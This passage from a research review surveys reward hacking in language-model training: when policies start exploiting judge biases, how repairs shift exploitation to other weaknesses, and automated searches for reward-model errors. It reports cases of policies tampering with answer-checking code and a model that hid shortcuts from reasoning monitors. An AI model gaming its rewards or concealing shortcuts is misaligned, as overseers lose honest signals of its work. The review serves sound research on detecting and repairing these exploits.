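| Self-praise | Medical | step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | step 478 | 0.53 |
| Warm closing phrases | Instructions | none | – |
| Three-part layout | Medical | none | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good ones. Features with higher ratios tended to have earlier onsets (a rank correlation of −0.83, though over only six settings). Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good responses, reinforcing those responses also reinforces the feature, so it becomes more common even without the bonus.

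This fits the idea of exposure but doesn't test it. The bonus was the same size everywhere, so much of the difference in onset could come from how often the policy produced each feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two settings without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the policy to find during the run. They don't report how common the features were at the start, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

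They distinguish how soon a policy discovers a bias from how fast it then exploits it. In the medical runs that rewarded particular words, the share of responses with those words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. The three-part layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to only 30%. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected that speed, although a larger bonus made exploitation start sooner.

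The layout may have spread slowly because it was hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the original model for each feature, it succeeded 100% of the time with the words, 99% with warm closings, 95% with self-praise and 66% with the layout. But self-praise had the latest onsets even though it was easy to write on request. So a policy's ability to produce a pattern on request is a poor measure of its tendency to write that pattern unasked.

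### Exploits that nobody seeded

Seeding gives researchers control over propensity, but it creates most of the risk they measure. Even if a judge accepted all 19 natural instances that Lyu and colleagues found, the exposure would be below 0.03. Extending their timing formula that far would put the onset more than 10,000 steps into training. Consistent with that estimate, their three unseeded runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Yet the 7-billion-parameter policies trained by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues began producing similar strings without any seeding. Those policies presumably had higher propensities, either from the start or after some training, but neither team measured propensity.

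A permissive judge is not enough to make a model learn an exploit in unseeded training either. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 GRPO runs with four models and four mixtures of rewards. In one run, the model learned after about 400 steps to write answers with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. On a test of short factual questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of that model's answers correct, though only 6.7% contained the right answer.

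GPT-4o also gave other models' answers higher marks after they were rewritten to add this kind of formatting without changing the content. Four of the 16 runs used only a maths reward, not the judge. Of the 12 policies trained with the judge, one exploited this bias, though all of them could have. Su doesn't report how often each model used the format before training, so we can't tell whether exposure would have identified that run.

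Training data can accidentally make a model more likely to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles that they could also pass by tampering with the code that checked their answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, then cheated in 80–90% of their responses at the peak of training, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated.

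Fine-tuning also seems to have affected how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B disabled the check, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without fine-tuning changed the target number to one it could reach. The checker was ordinary code, so either method would earn the reward every time, and the difference probably came from each model's propensity to try one method over the other. The two models also differed in size, however, so fine-tuning may not explain the difference in propensity.

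A policy's starting rate of cheating does not determine when cheating will take over. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on flaws in the reward. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tested this in 325 coding runs with rewards from program tests. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the point where half of their responses cheated. Sampling more responses per problem made policies reach it sooner, as the N in the exposure formula would suggest.

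Cheating also tended to take over earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct answers compete with the cheating. Using a simulator to order the same problems delayed the takeover by an average of 96.6%. We can rank patterns within a run by exposure, but to compare different training plans we also need to know the order of problems and the learning rate.

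Measuring propensity is harder when a pattern is rare. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples for each starting policy and set of problems, enough to detect a pattern that appears about once in 1,300 responses. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate smaller probabilities by steering a model toward an exploit and then correcting for the steering. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend helped predict which kinds of exploit would emerge. EleutherAI fine-tuned on exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, so the method still needs to be tested in ordinary training.

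All these estimates require knowing which pattern to look for. Lyu and colleagues' detectors recognise only the 14 patterns, so a policy that settled on a fifteenth would have been counted as not exploiting the judge. Two annotators checked the detectors on 150 outputs, including wrong answers that a judge had accepted and that matched none of the patterns. The paper doesn't report how often such answers occurred, or how many were new exploits rather than ordinary grading mistakes.

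## When one weakness is repaired, does the policy turn to another?

When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy exploited, the policy soon exploited another. They had planted all the patterns themselves, so a substitute was always available. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from the reward can also make a policy exploit another when nobody planted the biases. They call this reward bias substitution.

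Their argument starts from two facts about reward models. Features that a reward model overrates, such as length and confidence, partly track quality, which is why the model learned to reward them. These features are also correlated with each other. A repair aimed at one feature leaves the reward for the others in place and can change how much of them the policy produces.

Repairing one bias can expose another that it had been masking. For example, many reward models score longer answers higher and hesitant answers lower, and a hedge makes an answer both longer and more hesitant. Suppose the extra length adds 0.3 points and the hesitation subtracts 0.3. The two errors cancel out, so a policy that hedges on half of the questions it is unsure about would not raise its reward by hedging more or less often. If a developer then removes the length bonus, each hedge lowers the score by 0.3 points.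 At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of hedging fall by a factor of exp(3), or about 20, so it hedges on only about 5% of those questions.

GRPO can add to this because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. If length, confidence and quality vary independently and each adds one unit of variance to the reward, a one-unit difference in confidence changes the advantage by 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Removing the length term raises this to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The effect of quality rises by the same amount, so the repair strengthens both the useful signal and the remaining bias.

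### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy against the Llama-based Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty for length:

r′(y) = r(y) − λ · (number of tokens in y) / 100

The 12 training runs used penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. Every run used GRPO for 600 steps with β = 0.02. The trained policies then answered questions from MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which asks factual questions with free-form answers. On TriviaQA the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

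| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

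The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But with λ = 8, the policy got many more open-ended questions wrong while reporting slightly higher confidence in its answers. Training without a penalty did not have this effect, so the penalty caused it.

Most of the overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy: between λ = 0 and λ = 8, stated confidence rose by 4 points and accuracy fell by 15. So it is not clear that the policy was exploiting a preference for confidence. Lamparth and colleagues think it was, because reward models penalize hedges and a length penalty also discourages them, but they did not test whether that preference drove the change. They also did not measure whether the policy refused more questions, though they consider refusals an unlikely explanation.

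The size of the penalty also matters. With λ = 8, responses became shorter than they had been before training, so the penalty probably more than canceled the bias toward length and may have added a bias toward brevity. With λ = 4, responses stayed close to their original length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The harm also varied between runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8.

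Sycophancy did not clearly change in this experiment, although a length penalty could have favoured it. In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues looked at 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. The lack of a clear change in sycophancy despite this correlation suggests that penalising one feature does not always move the policy to a correlated one.

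Some earlier evidence comes from a study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, which applied the same kind of penalty in PPO training to three other policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining exploit was excessively cautious refusal. The study showed these refusals only through examples and did not compare how often penalized and unpenalized policies refused.

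### What can happen after a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the repaired reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any flawed feature other than the repair's target changed.

| | Other flawed features stay the same | Another flawed feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
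| Quality stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

Overcorrection means that the repair removed something useful, or removed too much. A likely example is the reversed length bias of newer reward models, which penalize long maths solutions even when they are correct. A repair tends to have no effect when the policy hardly used the feature before the repair.

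### Why a fixed test set cannot tell these outcomes apart

Developers usually check a repair on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every response.

The proof is a small example. Each response has a length L, a confidence C and a quality Q. Only quality matters, but the reward model's score is L + C + Q. The repair removes L, so the score becomes C + Q. In the test set, the three features are independent and follow standard normal distributions.

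The starting policy's responses also follow normal distributions with variance 1, but its features may be correlated. KL-penalized training then raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing L from the reward therefore changes the trained policy as follows:

change in average confidence = −corr(L, C) / β

change in average quality = −corr(L, Q) / β

The table shows four starting policies with β = 1.

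| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same test set, reward model and repair, so every score computed from them is also the same. The outcome depends on the correlations in the starting policy, and the test set contains no information about those.

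The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, whereas this table uses −0.5. With +0.5, confidence falls after the repair instead of rising. Lamparth and colleagues still classify the third case as substitution because their definition counts any change in another flawed feature. That is a loose use of the word, since a policy that becomes less confident has hardly turned to exploiting confidence. The reward for confidence is the same before and after the repair, so confidence changes in this example only because it is correlated with length.

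The normal distributions and the simple sum keep the formulas short, but the result doesn't depend on them. It requires only that the test responses come from a different source than the starting policy. If the test set consisted of that policy's own responses, a developer who knew β could estimate both trained policies without training them, by weighting each response by exp(r/β), first with the old reward as r and then with the new one. The estimate becomes unreliable if the trained policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes, because the test set will contain few or none of them.

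Fixed tests can still be useful, because the theorem shows only that they can fail, not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. A developer can reasonably use such a benchmark to discard bad reward models, but not to certify that a repair worked.

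*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives a practical example of such a failure. The researchers made a model prone to producing strings that its verifier wrongly accepted. One string worked on every prompt, and the others each worked on a single prompt. They then compared a patch that blocked the universal string with one that blocked all the prompt-specific strings. Both patches removed the same number of false positives, so a fixed test rated them equally.

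After reinforcement learning, the patches differed by 6 points even when each prompt had its own policy. A shared policy can learn the universal string on one prompt and use it on others. This seems to have widened the gap by another 32 points at a high learning rate but only about 2 at a low one. The verifier's reward stayed at 0.973 or above with both patches, so a developer watching the training reward would have noticed nothing either.

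Measuring the trained policies does separate the outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues state this as a second theorem, though it follows almost directly from the definitions, because a developer who knows how quality and every other flawed feature changed can look up the outcome in the table. Getting those measurements is harder, since it requires a trusted measure of quality and a list of features to track. A clean result rules out substitution only among the features on that list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing each repair on starting policies from two different model families.

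### What 30 published repairs measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the survey's own re-tests. Another 12 measured the resulting policy and reported better quality, but they did not report how other flawed features changed, so we can't rule out that the policy turned to another weakness. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy's responses became. Most of these repairs may have worked, but the evidence is too incomplete to tell.

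One re-test shows how a repair can pass its own check and still fail in use. The repair fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, this lowered the average size of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But that correlation was calculated across answers to different prompts, while best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

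When each repaired reward model was used to pick the best of 64 answers, the length-controlled win rate was lower than before the repair for two of the five models and higher for two, by less than 2 points in each case. On maths problems, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and colleagues used the method's default settings and did not tune them for each reward model, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

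### Other penalties that moved the problem

In an experiment Nagori described in November 2026, a penalty on formatting raised verbatim copying from 27% to 99%. Copying earns reward when the verifier checks each statement against source documents, because a copied sentence always agrees with its source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies this exploit in long answers based on retrieved documents, and finds that common defences shift it without eliminating it.

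In October 2026, Google described a related accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it had applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy learned to leave out the evidence that a developer would use to find the shortcuts, instead of moving to a different bias in a verifier, and this is arguably worse.

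If the policy turns to another weakness after each repair, a developer can keep making repairs during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates this. A language model reads groups of recent responses and looks for serious flaws that the high-scoring ones share and the low-scoring ones lack. Each flaw becomes a new penalty. The model's instructions list the existing penalties so that it doesn't repeat them, and allow it to return an empty list so that it doesn't penalize real quality. This could catch a new exploit soon after it appears, but only if the language model recognises it as a flaw.

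### Editing the reward model from inside

The length and hedging corrections of Fein and colleagues work without retraining the reward model. For length, the difference between the model's average final-layer activations on verbose and concise correct answers, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The researchers remove that direction from the activation h of every new response before the model computes its score:

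h′ = h − (p · h) p

In tests with best-of-64 selection, the length edit reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04. Lamparth and colleagues report that four of the five edited models chose better answers than their originals, winning 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons, while the AllenAI model won only 46.2%. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all the gain came from the old DeBERTa model.

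The length edit did better than the fitted curve on the bias it targeted, but we don't know whether it caused substitution. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy against the edited models, and the best-of-n test did not measure whether the selected answers had become more confident or sycophantic. Fein and Lamparth co-authored both papers, so an independent comparison of the two methods would be useful.

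*BiasReducer* edits only the last step of the reward model, where a vector of weights w turns the activation into a score. It first learns which directions in the activations correspond to features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For a feature with direction c, the edit is

w′ = w − λ · (w · c) / (c · c) · c

where λ sets its strength. For each new dataset, the method ranks the features by how strongly they affect the scores and combines edits for up to four of them. It doesn't need to know which responses people preferred.

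The researchers retrained policies with GRPO, using the original and edited versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the results.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
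| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Responses became shorter without becoming more sycophantic, and quality held or improved. This is better evidence than most repairs have, because it measures a trained policy on more than one flawed feature. But the main comparison leaves out factual accuracy and stated confidence, both of which the length penalty harmed. A general quality rating might not reveal a problem with either.

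### Repairs that do not name a bias in advance

The edits above work on features that a developer has listed. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) instead uses the reward model to find its own errors. Its method, REFORM, steers a language model toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly, such as a good response with a low score. REFORM then fine-tunes the reward model on a small number of these failures.

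On two preference datasets, REFORM improved the reward model's robustness by an average of 35–45% without making it worse on ordinary data. Pathmanathan and Huang also used the repaired models for best-of-n selection, PPO and DPO, so they tested the repair's effect on trained policies too. Response quality held steady and spurious correlations fell. This is evidence against the policies having simply switched from one measured feature to another, though they could still have exploited something that wasn't measured.

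Two earlier results suggest the same thing. Adv-RM's retraining rounds kept policies stable for longer, and training a judge on truncated answers made it reject near-empty responses that looked nothing like its training examples. The second result comes from fixed responses, so it is weak evidence about which exploit a policy would turn to next.

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the judge unchanged and removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A response that is better on many criteria keeps its advantage in most draws, while a response whose advantage depends on a single criterion loses it whenever that criterion is removed.

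Randomly removing criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tested removing similar criteria as a block, which improved the results further.

They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policies on separate benchmarks. The table shows the average scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

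| Policy | Medical: full rubric | Medical: 30% removed | Medical: 50% removed | Science: full rubric | Science: 30% removed | Science: 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The two peaks were about equally high.

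The researchers also found that dropout reduced the share of criteria that only the weaker judge credited and kept responses more varied, whereas responses from ordinary training drifted toward templates. Both findings suggest that the policy did not simply swap one template for another. However, the stronger judge also graded against rubrics, so it could have missed errors that no criterion covers, such as the extra false claims that Mahmoud and colleagues found in longer medical answers.

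## Do the exploits fall into a few families, or does the list keep growing?

Repairing one weakness at a time can succeed only if the weaknesses eventually run out. If the list of exploits is closed, every exploit is a variation on one of a few verifier errors. New searches should then mostly find known errors, and training a verifier on some exploits in a family should protect it against the rest. If the list is open, each wider or stronger search should find a new kind of error, and a repair should help only with the pattern it targets.

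### Published lists sort by different things

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early list of 12 biases in language model judges. Its framework, CALM, changes one thing about a comparison and checks whether the verdict changes. Some of the 12 concern the response, such as its length, emotional tone or a fake citation. Others concern the circumstances, such as which answer came first, or a note to the judge that 90% of people prefer one of them.

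Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, also list 12 biases, but they keep only six of the earlier entries and split one of those, bias about social groups, into gender and race. They add formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, concrete detail and a preference for an answer that seems to follow second thoughts. They reject one earlier entry, "fallacy oversight", because a judge that misses a logical mistake may lack the ability to see it, which they count as an error and not a bias.

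Other researchers sort the exploits by different criteria. Liu and colleagues, who built the legal test pairs in *HARVE*, group 13 patterns by the kind of deception. Fein and colleagues separate biases by whether removing a single direction from a reward model's activations corrects them. Zhang and colleagues, who found the gibberish that outscores GPT-5, classify attacks by search method and by whether a person can read the result.

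| Classification | What it sorts on | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | The visible feature or circumstance that changes the verdict | 12 biases |
| Zhou and colleagues | Where the irrelevant cue lies: surface of the response, context, order of presentation, identity | 4 categories, 12 biases |
| Liu and colleagues | Kind of deception: false authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement, answering another question, polish over errors | 5 categories, 13 patterns |
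| Fein and colleagues | Response to a linear correction | 2 classes: length, hedging and position yield; sycophancy and model style resist |
| Zhang and colleagues | Search method (manual, gradient, reinforcement learning) and readability | 5 of 6 combinations filled |

The number of families therefore depends on how finely the exploits are described. Ye and colleagues class a fake citation as "authority bias", while Liu and colleagues separate made-up cases from real citations that don't support the point. The finer division matters for the largest InternLM2 reward model, which failed to prefer the sound answer in 2% of pairs with made-up cases and 21% of pairs with irrelevant citations.

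The number of families depends on how broadly we define them. A reward model's score comes from one vector of weights, so at that level all its exploits belong to a single family. If we give every fooling text its own entry, the list is practically endless. This also affects the three kinds of undeserved rubric credit, whose proportions stayed stable across judges and subjects partly because the labels left out all subject matter.

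For a developer, a useful family is one whose exploits can all be fixed by the same repair. Fein and colleagues' division comes closest to this, but it applies to a bias in a particular model rather than to that bias in general. All five reward models they tested favoured some positions in a list of options, by 2% to 28%, and the correction clearly reduced this bias in three of them. Removing the whole direction for stated confidence damaged calibration in both Llama-based models. Removing half of it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.27 to 0.33 in the AllenAI model, but left it at 0.35 in the Skywork model.

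Zhang and colleagues' classification describes the searches more than the verifiers, and is useful mainly for showing which searches nobody had tried. Before their attack, the table had no example of reinforcement learning being used to search for unreadable text, and it still has no example of a gradient-based search for such text.

### What automated searches find

If researchers only test features they already suspect, their lists will look closed whatever the truth is. Wang and colleagues, whose search found that a Skywork reward model rewards invented details, tried to avoid this by having language models propose the features. They ran the search separately on 20 topics, such as medical advice and requests for opinions on politics:

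1. Six language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model compares answers to the same prompt and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, so that it doesn't just recite known ones.
3. The researchers test each feature on rewritten answers, as they did for invented details, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.
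4. The search keeps the features that best combine a high reward with the judge's disapproval, and a language model proposes variations on them. This repeats over five rounds, with 320 candidate features in total.
5. The survivors face new prompts and three different rewriters, with a statistical correction for testing many features at once.

A manual check for duplicates and harmless features left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On another set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

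The strangest finding was that the reward model preferred triple spaces between words. The search started from a typo in one sampled answer about politics. Its first variation was spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward by 0.40. Doubled words then lowered it by 0.76, and extra spacing raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, but the judge preferred them in only 3% of comparisons. The reward model's preference appeared on most, but not all, topics that called for ordinary conversational text.

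Probably no one would think to suspect triple spaces, so this candidate is good evidence that the list is open. Many of the other candidates are more familiar. Three are false claims (a quotation, a search the model never ran, and an ability to learn continuously), two add technical-sounding terms, two encourage believers in conspiracy theories, and one is a preference for long bullet points. By this rough count, about half of the 17 candidates are special cases of older entries.

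The same experiments show that a bias can depend on the prompt. On 512 varied prompts, the reward model favoured bold text but none of six other kinds of formatting. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A complete catalogue would have to include which prompts each bias applies to, which makes it much harder to finish.

Wang and colleagues also compared deep and wide searches that tested the same number of candidates. Five rounds of variation found more than three, and three found more than a single large round. We would expect this if the list were open, but they ran each version only once.

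*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look more like a closed list. The search starts with seven known biases and adds them to wrong answers. When this fools a judge, the judge has to explain its verdict at length, and a larger model reads the explanations and names the biases behind them. After merging duplicates, the researchers test each new bias on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers, and keep those that raise the judge's error rate.

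| Judge | Original error rate | Validated biases | Average error rate with a bias added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.6% | 48 | 53.1% |
| InternLM3 8B | 45.3% | 19 | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9% | 41 | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.4% | 27 | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 29 | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 19 | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.9% | 14 | 42.7% |

Most searches had nearly stopped finding new biases after four rounds, and within the Qwen2.5 family the larger judges had fewer. But these counts are uncertain, because any increase in the error rate was enough to validate a bias, so a harmless change could pass by chance about half the time. The smallest judge was also close to guessing before the search began, so it is unclear what 48 separate biases would mean for it.

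*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. It tested whether adding the feature named in each explanation to the lower-scoring response raised that response's reward, and whether removing the feature from the higher-scoring response lowered its reward. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, 43% to 45% of the explanations from the trained models passed both tests.

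They identified six potential exploits of this reward model from 50 pairs of responses: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, broadening the topic, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Most of these were already known, but the explainer's training data included two collections of known reward-hacking patterns, which may have biased it toward finding familiar ones.

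The last of the six is surprising because reward models usually penalize hedges. In the paper's example, the answer "around 70% accuracy" gains a clause claiming 80–90% confidence in the estimate, although nothing in the question supports that figure. Apparently, an exploit can express uncertainty as well as confidence, as long as the uncertainty looks rigorous.

### A search can stop finding errors too early

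A search that no longer finds anything new may still have missed most of the errors. Suppose a judge has 20 common errors and 1,000 rare ones, and each round of search has a 60% chance of finding any given common error and a 0.1% chance of finding any given rare one. The expected number of new errors per round is then

13.0, 5.8, 2.9, 1.8

After four rounds, the search has found about 23 or 24 errors and seems to be converging, but more than 99% of the rare errors remain unfound. Lai and colleagues' searches could have slowed for the same reason.

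Automated searches are also limited in which exploits they can find. Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases in a reward model and checked whether the first step of the search proposed them. That step worked best for features that appeared in some, but not nearly all, of the sampled answers, so a feature that the six models never produce has to arise later, as a variation on another feature. The search also discards any feature that the judge, Claude, favors, so it can't report an error that Claude shares with the reward model.

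Other choices inflate the count. "Verbosity" and "length" are the same bias under two names, and a paper probably attracts more interest by naming a new bias than by rediscovering an old one. Language models decide which candidates are duplicates, and making their instructions slightly stricter or looser could change the total considerably. We therefore can't conclude much from whether a search reports 6 biases or 48.

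### Does a repair protect against related exploits?

A better test is to repair a verifier against some patterns and see what happens to the others. Liu and colleagues did this with eight reward models. For each model, they chose the three or four legal patterns it handled worst. They took the average difference in activations between flawed and sound answers in cases that fooled the model, and removed the resulting directions from the weight vector that produces the score.

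On the targeted patterns, the reward models' preference for the sound answer rose by more than 20 percentage points on average. On the other legal patterns, it went from 90% to 89%, by our calculation from the published results. So the repair did not carry over even to patterns from the same domain, several of which were in the same category of deception as the targeted ones. These other patterns had little room to improve, though, because the researchers had targeted the weakest ones.

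Outside law, preference for the sound answer rose by about 6 points when the flawed one answered a different question, and fell by about 1 point when polished writing hid errors. The paper says that performance on untargeted patterns improved for all eight models, but its table shows gains for five and losses for three.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a general preference for elaborate writing explains all the patterns. They estimated a "style" direction from the difference between the longest and shortest quarters of sound answers. It overlapped with the directions for the legal patterns (an average cosine similarity of 0.40, where 1 means identical), so the patterns have something in common. But removing only the style direction lowered performance on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points. Style is therefore not a single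 root cause that a developer could remove.

The results of retraining are slightly more hopeful. He and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the worse response contained one of the exploits they had found. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on two test sets.

| Reward model | Test set | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
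|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Liu and colleagues' | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Zhou and colleagues' | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| FsfairX | Liu and colleagues' | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | Zhou and colleagues' | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | Liu and colleagues' | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | Zhou and colleagues' | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

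On Liu and colleagues' test set, ordinary data accounted for more than half of each gain. The targeted data added more on Zhou and colleagues' set, which also tests length and assertiveness. Much of that benefit may therefore come from patterns similar to those in training.

The best evidence that training against one exploit protects against others in the same family still comes from the judges that were trained to reject truncated openings and then also rejected a lone colon. Protection across families seems less likely, since a reward model that withstands Adv-RM's fluent attacks may still fail on gibberish.

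### Where do the errors come from?

A reward model's errors don't all come from one dataset that a developer could hope to clean. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it starts from. The study tested ten leading open-weight reward models using word lists validated by psychologists. Models built on Llama favoured words about "agency", and those built on Gemma favoured words about "communion", the two main dimensions the psychologists use.

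The difference appeared even when the preference data and the training procedure were identical. Christian and colleagues traced it to the probabilities that the original language models assign to words, and found that it persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. The preference for communion shows that cleaning the preference data can't remove every bias, though it is not in itself an exploit.

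A reward model's preferences also depend on its annotators. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to write rubrics that make a judge agree with a given reward model. They compared a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences with one trained on the preferences of experts in OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users' model rewarded confident answers that accepted the user's premise, and concrete results even if they had small inaccuracies. The rubric for the experts' model penalized invented specifics and long lists of options. The two groups rated different prompts and responses, so the raters' tastes may not explain the whole difference.

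For ordinary users, the rubrics matched about 76% of the reward model's choices on new pairs. About eight readable criteria therefore account for much of what this reward model rewards. Some of the mismatches are probably noise from the judge that applies the rubric, and others may reflect preferences that nobody has put into words.

### A grouping by the verifier's error

The grouping below is original to this report and sorts the exploits by what seems to go wrong in the verifier. Experiments have rarely established these causes directly, so the grouping is a hypothesis to test.

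| Error | Exploits it would explain | Does a repair carry over within the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a usual sign of quality as quality | Padding, bold text, confidence, invented details, agreement with the user | Mostly not |
| Treating a claim about the response as evidence | Self-praise, false authority, refusals that declare themselves correct | Unclear; demanding supporting quotations worked against self-praise |
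| Grading something other than the response | Master keys, a lone "{", responses that imitate the judge's prompt | Yes for near-empty responses |
| Accepting less than a criterion requires | Partial, implied or loosely related content | Untested |
| Scoring unfamiliar text arbitrarily | Gibberish, missing punctuation | Only against similar attacks |

Five groups cover most of the documented exploits, which seems to favour a closed list. But if each group were one error, a single repair should fix all its members, and that is clearly not true of the largest group. The linear correction that works for length doesn't work for sycophancy, and Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty can leave a policy more overconfident.

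Grouping the exploits that rely on claims into one family is doubtful too. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning made their verifier much more willing to accept false authority, but hardly more willing to accept vague claims that the answer is correct. If the same error caused both, we would expect the two increases to be more similar.

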